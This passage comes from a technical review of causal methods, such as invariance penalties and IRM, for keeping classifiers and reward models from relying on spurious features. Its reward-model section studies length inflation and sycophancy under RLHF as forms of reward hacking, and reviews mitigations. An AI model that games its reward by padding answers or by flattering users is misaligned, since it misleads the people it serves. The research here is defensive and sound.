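- conditional: the sum over y = 0 and y = 1 of MMD(P(f(X) | V = 0, Y = y), P(f(X) | V = 1, Y = y))

Training then minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The method needs data from only one environment.

The two penalties conflict whenever V and Y correlate. Suppose both are balanced and agree 30% of the time. A predictor gives a positive answer for 80% of cases with Y = 1 and 20% of cases with Y = 0, whatever the value of V, so its conditional penalty is zero. Among cases with V = 1, the share of positive answers is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. Among cases with V = 0, it is 62%. If a and b are the rates of positive answers for Y = 1 and Y = 0, the gap is

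(a − b) · (P(Y = 1 | V = 1) − P(Y = 1 | V = 0)).

This is zero only if V and Y are uncorrelated or if a = b, and when a = b the prediction carries no information about the label.

Training with the marginal penalty on such data can close the gap in two ways. The model can become less informative about Y, which lowers its accuracy. Or it can give more positive answers when V = 1 and fewer when V = 0, which makes its predictions depend on V.

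The conditional penalty can also be the wrong choice. In the earlier example where the confounder acts on the label directly, S is independent of V, so a predictor that copies S has a marginal penalty of zero. But among cases with Y = 1, S is 1 in 56% of those with V = 1 and 72% of those with V = 0, so the conditional penalty would push the model away from S.

### Experiments with matched and mismatched penalties

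Veitch and colleagues tested the theory by fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, on several data sets. The first used Amazon reviews of clothing, with the rating as the label. They generated a random V and added it to the text by altering common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" when V = 1. V and Y agreed in 30% of the training examples. Since reviewers write the text to explain their rating, the data are anti-causal and the conditional penalty should be the appropriate one.

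They then switched V in each test review and counted how often the predicted label changed. It changed for 1.4% of reviews with the conditional penalty, and for 2.8% in the best result with the marginal penalty. A strong marginal penalty could also make the predictions stable, but with much lower accuracy on unedited reviews, as the calculation above suggests.

A second experiment used the sentiment of real reviews as V, recorded by the star rating. In the anti-causal version, the label Y was whether the product belonged to the "Clothing" category, since the product affects what reviewers write. In the other version, the label was whether readers found the review helpful. V and Y again agreed 30% of the time in training. The stress test swapped positive and negative adjectives.

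The matching penalty reduced sensitivity to these swaps in both versions. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than it was without any penalty. The matching penalty also helped when the correlation between V and Y changed. When V and Y agreed 80% of the time, the ordinary model of helpfulness did worse than chance, while models with the matching penalty kept more of their accuracy. The models with the matching penalty were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary model on data like the training set, where the correlation had been useful.

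The third data set was MNLI, in which each example is a pair of sentences and the label is whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the data are anti-causal. They often used words like "not" to write contradictions, and V indicates whether such a word is present. The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer to every input, so its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

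### Limits of the guarantee

A predictor can satisfy the right independence condition without being counterfactually invariant, because the condition constrains only the overall distribution of predictions, while invariance requires the prediction for each input to stay the same when V changes. Suppose a model gives positive answers to half of all reviews when V = 0, and would give them to the other half if V were 1. Every prediction changes with V, but the share of positive answers stays at 50%. The independence can also be misleading if the training data lack some values of V, or if an unrecorded common cause affects both V and the input. Veitch and colleagues conclude that the independence is necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance, and that observational data cannot establish that a predictor is invariant.

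They also prove that, under the conditions below, the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss in training also has the lowest expected loss of any invariant predictor in a new environment. This result applies when the causal graph and the label frequencies P(Y) stay the same, and only the distribution of the confounder or the selection rule changes.

For anti-causal data, no further condition is necessary. If the input causes the label, the association must be purely spurious and must come from selection or confounding, not both. The confounded case also requires additive effects:

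Y = g(X_S) + k(U) + noise,

where g and k can be any functions and the noise averages zero for every value of X_S. The earlier direct example meets this condition, because S raises the probability of a positive label by 0.20 for either value of U. If the disease instead raised that probability at one hospital but not at another, the relation between S and Y would depend on the mix of hospitals. A predictor that fits one mix would then be wrong for another, even if it ignored V completely.

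The requirement of fixed label frequencies is less restrictive for anti-causal data. P(X_S | Y) does not change in such data, so the label-shift correction described earlier can adjust an invariant predictor to new label frequencies.

Invariance can also remove useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers more (V → X_SV → Y). An invariant predictor has to ignore that extra detail, even if it is helpful in every environment. The invariant predictor therefore does not always have the best worst-case performance. It does if the association is purely spurious and every value of V occurs with more than one label.

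### Extension to recommender systems

Feder, Horowitz and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2022) applied these results to recommender systems, where the label is whether a user chooses an item and the environment, such as the year or the shop, takes the place of V. They argue that the causal direction depends on how the user reasons. A "causal" user treats an item's value as the result of its description and rating, while an "anti-causal" user thinks the item's value led to the description. Models of causal users need the marginal penalty and models of anti-causal users need the conditional one, whatever else the users believe.

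Feder and colleagues simulated the choices of causal users from about three million beer reviews, with different types of beer in fashion each year. When fashions changed sharply, accuracy with the marginal penalty stayed stable, while the alternatives failed. It was not the best choice in two years when fashions resembled those in the training data. For anti-causal users, they coloured pictures of clothes red or green to match simulated choices. Only the conditional penalty worked well when the relation between colour and choice reversed. Because they simulated the choices, the experiments support the matching rule but are not evidence of which type real users are.

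Users of the same type may still need separate models. Some believe that a recommendation follows from an item's attributes, while others suspect the platform chooses which attributes to show to support its recommendation. Two such groups can make identical choices in the training data but have different best invariant predictors. In a simulation with both groups, separate models with the conditional penalty scored 75.6% and 85.2% in a new environment, compared with 64.6% and 78.1% for a joint model.

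### Answer length and human preference

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores. If longer answers tend to win the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model will write longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard training method doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, or word fragments. A version of the method with rescaled rewards kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the score on a test of chat quality from 77.2 to 92.8.

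*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies Veitch and colleagues' penalties to reward models. The marginal penalty divides answers into bins by length and adds up the MMD between the reward distributions of every pair of bins. The conditional penalty does the same separately for preferred and rejected answers. The paper's causal graph includes a direct arrow from length to the recorded preference, because raters may favour answers for being long.

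If that arrow were the only link between length and preference, the marginal penalty would be appropriate. The path S → Y ← V is closed at Y, so a reward based on quality alone would be independent of length. But length and preference are probably linked in other ways too. A longer answer can contain more useful information (V → X_SV → Y), and an invariant reward would have to ignore that information. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length.

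Length and quality may also share a common cause, such as a more capable writer producing answers that are both longer and better. This gives the graph V ← U → S → Y, where neither penalty fits. Suppose 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are good. A reward that measures quality perfectly and ignores length would then have different distributions for long and short answers, so the marginal penalty would be positive. Now suppose raters prefer 80% of good answers and 30% of poor ones, regardless of length. Among preferred answers, 86% of the long ones and 64% of the short ones are good, so the conditional penalty is also positive, although the gap between long and short answers is smaller.

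Raters read the answers before choosing, so natural preference data are not anti-causal. The strongest result for the conditional penalty comes from data with a different causal structure. To study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, Wang and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer with 80% probability and to the rejected one with 20% probability. They added it after the preference was known, so the label caused the phrase's presence, V, and the conditional penalty should fit.

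After training, 50 answers were generated for each test prompt. The share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase was 92.67% with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. These results agree with the theory, but they don't show that the conditional penalty is right for length. In a separate experiment on length, both penalties outperformed an ordinary reward model with a simple deduction for long answers.

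The matching penalty can also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues filtered film reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as music. This filtering selects on V and Y, so the conditional penalty should again be the matching one if the association is purely spurious. The conditional penalty reduced the models' dependence on the concepts most, but accuracy fell to about 60%, from 74% with an ordinary reward model. The marginal penalty raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant and shoe reviews, the conditional penalty was about as accurate as the marginal one, or more accurate.

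### Training on edited answers

If no penalty fits, researchers can try to create the missing counterfactuals. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, use a graph in which content and length affect each other and together shape the answer. They started from pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer, and had a language model rewrite answers to change either the length while keeping the meaning or the content while keeping the length. In 47.43% of these pairs, most of the length-only edits reversed a reward model's preference.

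They then trained reward models on edited pairs. On comparisons where people had preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so the training removed a strong preference for length but did not teach the model to recognize better short answers. Even so, the language model trained with the new reward saw its length-adjusted win rate against a reference model rise from 18.97% to 37.18%, while its average answer length fell by almost half.

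Other methods do not require a record of V. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify which attributes make an answer good. It then trains the reward model on pairs that differ in one such attribute, and on pairs labelled as ties that differ mainly in other ways. *RRM* (2024) adds training pairs designed to separate the answer's relation to its prompt from features such as length and format. The reward model's accuracy on a general test rose from 80.61% to 84.15%.

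In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead split the representation into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. An additional network is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction harder. In a test with an added opening phrase that correlated with preference, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reward model. On mathematical problems, the reward also varied little with answer length, whereas the ordinary models gave higher rewards to shorter answers.

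These are good results, but the training objective does not identify length as non-causal. It removes information about preference from the non-causal part, so a length feature that predicts preference could remain in the causal part without violating the objective. The evidence that the method removes such features is therefore experimental.

### Testing reliance by editing inputs

Stress tests can check whether any of these methods worked, but edits meant to change only V may change other features too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o tends to correct typos even when told to change only one attribute. In one example, they asked it to rewrite a typo-filled film review so that it no longer began with a vowel. The reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, although the first letter should not matter.

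Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. The second rewrite restores the original value of V, and the comparison is between the two rewrites:

effect of V = average of r(second rewrite) − r(first rewrite), for texts that start with V = 1.

For texts that start with V = 0, the sign is reversed. In the example, the second rewrite again began with a vowel but had no typos. Its reward was also −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. The method gives the right answer on average if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward adds to V's effect.

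When Reber and colleagues used this method on leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than the difference in average reward between long and short answers. They suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of comparing different answers. Kim and colleagues' figure of 47.43% avoids that problem but comes from single rewrites, so unintended changes made during rewriting may have contributed to it. Even a small effect of length on the reward could matter, because reinforcement learning searches for answers that raise the score. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates do not show how a language model trained with the reward will behave.

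These tests require someone to choose V first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step for text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface cues, each written as a short function that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps cues that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then has another model edit each cue out of the text while preserving the correct label, and measures how much the classifier's prediction changes.

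A correlation between a cue and a label in the data does not establish that a model uses the cue. On MNLI, the method found ten cues, including negation words and overlap between the two sentences. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, on six. One combination of words multiplied the odds of its label by about ten, but neither model relied on it. On two sets of film reviews, the method tested 13 sentiment words and phrases that correlated strongly with the label. Removing them while preserving the sentiment had almost no effect.

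Of 100 accepted edits checked, 94 preserved the correct label. However, the edits could still change other properties of the text, and the method often removed several cues at once. The measured change is therefore an upper limit on the effect of any one cue. The method also cannot find features that are hard to express as code, such as topic or style.

Each cue is a piece of code, so it can also record V for the whole data set without human annotation. Ravuru and Srivastava used these records to balance CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, and refit BERT's last layer. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% earlier work achieved with groups labelled by hand.

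They also searched for cues in RewardBench 2, a collection of human preferences, but did not test whether any reward model relies on them. In its safety section, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. A refusal can be the right answer to a dangerous request, so we can't tell from the size of the correlation alone whether a reward model should ignore it.

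## Choosing a constraint when only the environments are known

The penalties described so far require a record of V for every training example, which is often unavailable. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a model that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance differed between clinics, possibly because of room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops. Few data sets would record all of these for each photograph, but recording the clinic is easy.

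Knowing which clinic each example came from is useful because an unreliable feature may relate to the label differently from one clinic to the next. The common practice of pooling and shuffling the data destroys this information. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) keeps the environments (here, the clinics) separate and looks for relations that hold in all of them.

### How IRM works

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, divide a model into a representation h and a classifier w that turns h(X) into a prediction. If R_e is the average error in environment e, IRM solves this problem:

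minimize Σₑ R_e(w ∘ h), where w must also be the best possible classifier for h in each training environment.

For squared error and log loss, the condition means that the average label for a given value of h(X) is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

Suppose the labels are balanced and S agrees with the label 75% of the time in two environments, while V agrees with it 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. The optimal log-odds prediction from V = 1 is ln 9 = 2.20 in the first environment and ln 4 = 1.39 in the second, so no classifier that uses V alone is optimal in both. The optimal prediction from S = 1 is ln 3 = 1.10 in both. IRM therefore selects S, even though V predicts the label better in each environment.

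This problem is hard to solve directly because every condition contains an optimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues derive a practical version in four steps:

1. They replace the condition with a penalty for the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. An obvious choice is the squared difference between their weights, but it behaves badly. As h includes less and less of V, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight on V, so the penalty jumps at exactly the point where h ignores V.
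2. They therefore penalize the slope of the error with respect to w, which is zero when w is optimal and changes smoothly.
3. They fix w. Otherwise the model could shrink h and enlarge w by the same factor, which reduces the penalty without changing any prediction.
4. They set w to the number 1, so that h itself outputs the prediction.

The result is

minimize Σₑ [ R_e(h) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · h) at w = 1)² ].

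The penalty measures whether scaling all predictions up or down would reduce the error in an environment. In the example, let a model output log-odds of c when V = 1 and −c when V = 0. If p is the probability that c implies, and p_e is how often V agrees with the label in environment e, the slope of the error with respect to this scaling is c · (p − p_e). A model trained on the pooled data has p = 0.85, so it is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in the other. The squared slope is about 0.0075 in each, so λ must be about 19 before this model has a higher total loss than one that uses S alone.

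Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear model that is invariant across its training environments is invariant everywhere if those environments differ enough and there are more than d − r + d/r of them. Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent dimensions the representation keeps. With d = 100 and r = 10, the guarantee requires more than 100 environments. Two were enough in their image experiment, but they could not extend the proof to nonlinear models.

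That experiment introduced Colored MNIST. The label is whether a digit is at least 5, with a random 25% of the labels flipped. Colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. Test accuracy was 17.1% with ordinary training and 66.9% with IRM. A model given only grey images reached 73.0%. The flipped labels limit the expected accuracy of any model that ignores colour to 75%.

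### Three structures and their constraints

IRM requires the label to be independent of the environment once h(X) is known. Other methods require h(X) to have the same distribution in every environment, either overall or among examples with the same label. These conditions often contradict each other. Wang and Veitch work out which condition fits each causal structure.

They assume that only the distribution of the confounder U differs between environments (E → U) and that every other mechanism stays fixed. U is a common cause of V and Y, but it must not confound the relation between Y and X_S, the part of the input that V does not affect. They prove that only three families of graphs meet these conditions:

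| Family | Main arrows | What an invariant representation satisfies | Guarantee in a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | X_S ← Y ← U → V | h(X) ⊥ E given Y | Close to optimal if label frequencies change little |
| Confounded outcome | X_S → Y ← U → V | h(X) ⊥ E | None without further assumptions |
| Confounded descendant | V ← U → X_S → Y | Y ⊥ E given h(X) | The same predictor is optimal everywhere |

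The first two conditions are the same as those for a recorded V, with E replacing V, and they follow from the graphs in the same way. In the third family, X_S is a middle node in the chain E → U → X_S → Y, so conditioning on X_S blocks the path.

The retina photographs are anti-causal because the disease damages the blood vessels that the camera records. The earlier task of predicting whether readers will find a review helpful has a confounded outcome. For a confounded descendant, Wang and Veitch give the example of predicting a disease from medical tests of both its causes and its effects, where patient demographics differ between hospitals.

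The confounded-descendant family resembles the X-ray graph, for which neither penalty on a recorded V was suitable. Environments therefore offer a constraint that V does not. But the guarantee requires the input to contain the cause of the label, and an X-ray shows the disease imperfectly. Suppose an image indicates the disease correctly 80% of the time. A positive image then implies an 80% chance of disease at a hospital where half the patients are ill, but a 31% chance at one where a tenth are. The best prediction from the same image therefore differs between hospitals, even if the model ignores V completely.

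In the anti-causal family, only a change in label frequencies can make an invariant predictor suboptimal. If positive cases become twice as common, errors on them count twice as much. The label-shift correction described earlier can adjust for this.

A confounded outcome has no such guarantee because the label Y is, in general, a function of the input, the confounder U and noise. If each environment has its own value of U, the same input could lead to a different label in each one. Removing V from the representation doesn't prevent this. A stable predictor may still exist under extra assumptions, such as the additive effects and fixed label frequencies in Veitch and colleagues' earlier result.

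As with the penalties on a recorded V, the constraint has to fit the causal structure. Wang and Veitch cite a comparison by Combes and colleagues (2020) in which matching distributions within each label consistently worked better than matching them overall. They attribute this to the anti-causal structure of the benchmarks.

Data augmentation is a different approach that works for all three families. Developers alter V directly, for example by changing the brightness of a retina photograph, and require the representation to stay the same. If the alterations covered every possible value of V and left X_S unchanged, this would produce the best invariant predictor whatever the graph. In practice nobody can list every alteration, and some change more than intended, as when recolouring a bird makes it look like a different species.

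### How balancing the labels changes the assumption

IRM fits the confounded-descendant family, where P(Y | X_S) is stable. In the anti-causal family, P(X_S | Y) is stable instead, so P(Y | X_S) changes whenever the label frequencies do. Wang and Veitch therefore define a variant that weights each example by P₀(Y) / P_e(Y), where P₀ is a fixed set of label frequencies, so that every environment has the same balance of labels. They show that balancing labels changes which causal structure the method assumes. Many people who use IRM already balance labels, often without documenting it, and regard it as a technical convenience.

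They show this with two simulations that use only S, V and Y. Each has four training environments, in which V disagrees with the label between 5% and 20% of the time, and a test environment, in which it disagrees 90% of the time. S agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. In one simulation, the label causes S, and the share of negative labels ranges from 10% to 90% across the training environments. In the other, S causes the label, and S varies in the same way. The table shows each model's output in log-odds.

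| | S and V positive | S positive, V negative | S negative, V positive | S and V negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes S, IRM | 2.53 | −0.93 | −0.08 | −3.19 |
| Label causes S, IRM with balanced labels | 1.16 | 1.08 | −1.11 | −1.03 |
| S causes label, IRM | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| S causes label, IRM with balanced labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the label causes S, plain IRM relies heavily on V, and its outputs imply a test accuracy of 42.5%. Balancing the labels makes it rely on S instead and raises its accuracy to 75%, the best possible for a predictor that ignores V. When S causes the label, plain IRM already relies on S, and balancing removes the stable relation between S and the label. It lowers their agreement from 75% to about 61% in the environments where S is most uneven, and to about 72% in the other two. No useful relation is then the same in every environment, so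 the model assigns each label a probability of 50% in every case.

Colored MNIST has balanced labels in every environment, so the two versions of IRM are equivalent on it. Success on this dataset is therefore not evidence that plain IRM can handle anti-causal data whose label frequencies vary across environments.

### When IRM improves on ordinary training

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data IRM and ordinary training need. Under covariate shift, where P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, both methods approach the same ideal predictor. For a large class of models they need nearly the same number of examples, so neither is clearly better.

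The result differs when V is confounded with the label or caused by it. For the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues study, ordinary training stays biased towards V even with unlimited data. IRM can come within √ε of the desired predictor with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the amount of penalty allowed. This requires diverse environments, and their number must grow with the number of inputs, or with a power of that number for polynomial models.

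Ahuja and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST. The label-caused version is the original one. In the confounded version, the random event that flips a label also influences the colour. Colour alone then reveals almost nothing about the label, but together with the digit's shape it indicates whether the label has been flipped. The covariate-shift version has no flipped labels, and the experimenters created the correlation by discarding many of the images whose colour did not match the label. These are the test accuracies after training on 60,000 images:

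| Source of the colour's relation to the label | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, with P(Y \| X) unchanged | 91.9% | 90.4% |
| Label-caused | 28.0% | 67.2% |
| Confounded | 32.4% | 55.1% |
| Label-caused in about 80% of images, confounded in the rest | 40.3% | 67.2% |

IRM needed a lot of data to gain an advantage. With 5,000 images or fewer, both methods did worse than chance on the confounded and label-caused versions. Even with 60,000, IRM did slightly better than chance on the confounded version. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the confounded version may require more data than the label-caused one.

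A confounder does not always make IRM worthwhile. In a confounded regression task with 50 examples, IRM's estimates had less than half the error of ordinary regression's. With 2,000 examples, the two methods had equal error, because the confounder biased ordinary regression only slightly.

### Experiments with text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared shortcuts of different origins in text classification. They used a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to turn each text into 768 numbers, and trained only a linear layer on top, so the two methods differed only in their training objective.

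The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, which of four topics a news article covered, and whether a film plot came from a thriller or a romance. Grunenwald and colleagues treat the first two tasks as causal and the third as anti-causal. Each task had two training environments and three versions:

- **Label-caused:** they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, and never in the test.
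- **Confounded:** a hidden variable U altered some of the labels and also determined the inserted word. The word misreported U 1% or 10% of the time in training and always in the test.
- **Selection:** they inserted nothing, but chose texts so that star rating or length matched the label 70% or 90% of the time, and never in the test.

This table gives the test accuracy of ordinary training followed by that of IRM:

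| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-caused | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounded | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM was better in all nine comparisons, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new data that resembled the training set, it was worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because the shortcut was still useful there.

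The confounded results are less reliable than the others. To choose λ, Grunenwald and colleagues also ran both methods with several amounts of label noise. Ordinary training beat IRM in all 12 confounded settings, by 2.3 to 5.4 points at the λ they chose, although they write that IRM consistently did better. In those runs ordinary training scored at least 78% on the news articles, compared with 24.4% in the main experiment, and they do not explain the difference.

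The other two origins gave more consistent results. When the inserted word was label-caused, raising the label noise from 0% to 25% reduced the accuracy of ordinary training on book reviews from 41.2% to 6.1%, while IRM stayed at about 67%. A small difference between the training environments was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and larger differences tended to help more. If the environments don't differ, IRM can't identify the shortcut and behaves like ordinary training.

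#### Biographies and actor names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession, in a set of 397,000 short biographies. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one, then resampled the biographies so that gender matched the usual pattern 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because the professions were otherwise so easy to distinguish that gender didn't matter.

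Across ten pairs, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ordinary training to 78.8% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions (28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (58.4% to 85.3%), probably because gender is more useful when the professions are harder to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, which is still below chance.

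In the last experiment, the shortcut was an actor's name in a film review. Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. The names matched the sentiment 100% of the time in one training environment and 85% in the other, but only 5% of reviews contained such a name.

| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM with λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 75.9% | 71.6% |
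| Name matches the sentiment | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name contradicts the sentiment | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM depended less on the names but was less accurate overall. A weaker penalty, λ = 10, slightly improved overall accuracy but left most of the dependence in place. The averages also don't show that the effect differed between classes. With λ = 100, a misleading name lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points and raised it on positive reviews by 5.1. The model therefore still used the names, and for positive reviews the strong penalty had reversed their effect.

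### Three ways a confounded environment can vary

Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that a shortcut's origin matters less than whether the training environments reveal its instability, while Wang and Veitch conclude that the causal structure is decisive. They disagree largely because they allow different things to vary.

Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three ways in which confounded environments can differ: how closely V follows U, how strongly U affects the label, and how common each value of U is. In the earlier example where U acts on the label directly, U = 1 in half the cases, V copies U 95% of the time, and U = 1 raises the probability of a positive label by 0.60. The table shows how a second environment might differ from this one.

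| Change in the second environment | Share with Y = 1 when S = 1 | When S = 0 | When V = 1 | When V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 77% | 23% |
| V copies U only 80% of the time | 60% | 40% | 68% | 32% |
| U raises the probability by only 0.40 | 50% | 30% | 58% | 22% |
| U = 1 in 90% of cases | 84% | 64% | 80% | 39% |

If only the link between U and V changes, V becomes a weaker predictor while S predicts equally well, so the IRM objective favors S. Grunenwald and colleagues tested only this kind of variation.

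If U's effect on the label changes, the relation between S and Y changes too. Grunenwald and colleagues expect IRM to fail in this case, because the mechanism that produces the label is no longer stable.

Changing the prevalence of U leaves every mechanism fixed but still changes the best prediction from S. In the example, that prediction changes by 24 points, more than the best prediction from V does, so IRM's objective does not favor S. Wang and Veitch study this variation, and it illustrates why they find no general guarantee for a confounded outcome. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that IRM may then fail unless the text contains enough stable information about the label.

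Their experiments also kept the classes balanced in every environment, and they acknowledge that their anti-causal results do not extend to changing label frequencies. Balancing the classes removes the problem that Wang and Veitch identify in anti-causal data. The nine comparisons therefore show that IRM can reject shortcuts of several origins when the relation between S and Y is stable. Whether it is stable depends on the causal structure and the source of variation.

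Knowing what differs between the environments helps in choosing a method. Hospitals that use different scanners but have similar patients and labelling rules resemble the second row of the table. Hospitals with different labelling rules resemble the third row, and IRM is a poor choice for them even if V is obviously unstable.

### Objections to IRM

One objection is that the practical penalty is weaker than the condition it replaces. Wang and Veitch note that it fails in their three-variable setting for some error rates of S, as Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021. We can see how with squared error. Let S, V and Y take the values 1 and −1, with S and V independent given Y, and let the prediction be aS + bV. If s is the average of S · Y, and t_e is the average of V · Y in environment e, the penalty is zero when

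a² + b² + 2ab · s · t_e = a · s + b · t_e.

Setting b = 0 and a = s gives the desired predictor. But if a = 1/(2s), the terms that contain t_e cancel, so the penalty is zero in every environment as long as b² = 1/2 − 1/(4s²).

If S is wrong 10% of the time, s = 0.8, which gives a = 0.625 and b = 0.33. If V agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, this predictor has squared errors of 0.24 and 0.30. The best predictor that uses only S has a squared error of 0.36 in both, so the practical version of IRM ranks it lower. If V later agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the first predictor's error rises to 0.76. Adding more training environments would not help. The predictor fails the original condition, because the average label for a given prediction still differs between environments. The problem does not arise in this form on Colored MNIST,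 where S is wrong 25% of the time and no real value of b satisfies the equation.

Grunenwald and colleagues cite Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) for the concern that a model with enough capacity can satisfy the penalty without generalizing better. For example, a network that memorizes its training data predicts every label with near certainty, so its error and the slope are both close to zero in every environment, whether or not it relies on V. The DistilBERT experiments do not test this concern, because they trained only a linear layer.

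The third objection is that IRM rarely helps in practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) found no consistent advantage over ordinary training in their benchmark, and neither did Koh and colleagues (2021) in theirs, WILDS. Nastl and Hardt later found none on tabular data. Dranker and colleagues (2021) tried IRM on sentence pairs from MNLI and found little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, but more when they constructed environments that differed in a known bias.

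Ahuja and colleagues suggest that many image benchmarks come close to covariate shift, since people label the images from their content in much the same way in every environment. Ordinary training would then do as well as IRM. They also note that IRM cannot compare environments whose representations do not overlap, as may happen with photographs and sketches. Wang and Veitch add that researchers often apply a constraint to benchmarks without checking whether it fits the causal structure. These explanations are plausible, but they are not evidence that IRM would help on more carefully chosen data.

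The objections still apply to large networks and natural environments. The 2026 experiments strengthen the case for IRM when someone can construct environments where a suspected shortcut varies and little else does. But anyone who can do that already knows what the shortcut is, and may be able to record it and use a penalty on V instead. Grunenwald and colleagues did not compare IRM with such alternatives.

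### A method for anti-causal data

In *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2025) propose ACIA, a method for tasks where the label causes the input. ACIA learns one representation that keeps information about the environment, then computes a second from it that should discard that information. The main constraint is that the second representation, h(X), be independent of the environment E given the label Y, which matches Wang and Veitch's anti-causal family. Another penalty compares the labels predicted from h(X) with the labels expected under an intervention on Y. Training minimizes the loss in the environment where it is highest.

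The penalty Behnam and Wang write down is weaker than this independence. It averages h(X) within each label, averages those values over the labels, and then compares the results across environments. Suppose the average of h(X) is 0.8 for positive cases and 0.2 for negative ones at one hospital, and 0.6 and 0.4 at another. With balanced labels, both hospitals average 0.5 overall, so the penalty is zero even though h(X) depends on the hospital. Behnam and Wang describe the penalty as comparing each label separately, so their implementation may be stricter than the formula.

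On Camelyon17, the tumour-detection data set, ACIA's accuracy is 84.4% in the paper's results table but 87.0% in its text. The best of the ten other methods in the comparison scored 65.5%. ACTIR, Jiang and Veitch's anti-causal method, scored 60.5% in this comparison, but Jiang and Veitch had reported 77.7%. Using the table's figure, ACIA's advantage over ACTIR is 23.9 points with the new ACTIR score and 6.7 with the original one. Proper tuning removed most of the differences between methods in earlier work on these data, so a convincing test would have to tune every method equally well.

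ACIA's 99.2% on Colored MNIST is not comparable with the results above. A model that ignores colour can't be expected to exceed 75% when a quarter of the labels are flipped, so Behnam and Wang must have used an easier version.

Whether the constraint remains valid when a confounder shifts depends on what the confounder affects. In Wang and Veitch's anti-causal graph, the confounder U affects Y and V but has no direct effect on X_S. P(X_S | Y) therefore stays the same when U becomes more common, so the constraint remains valid, although the predictor may need correcting for new label frequencies.

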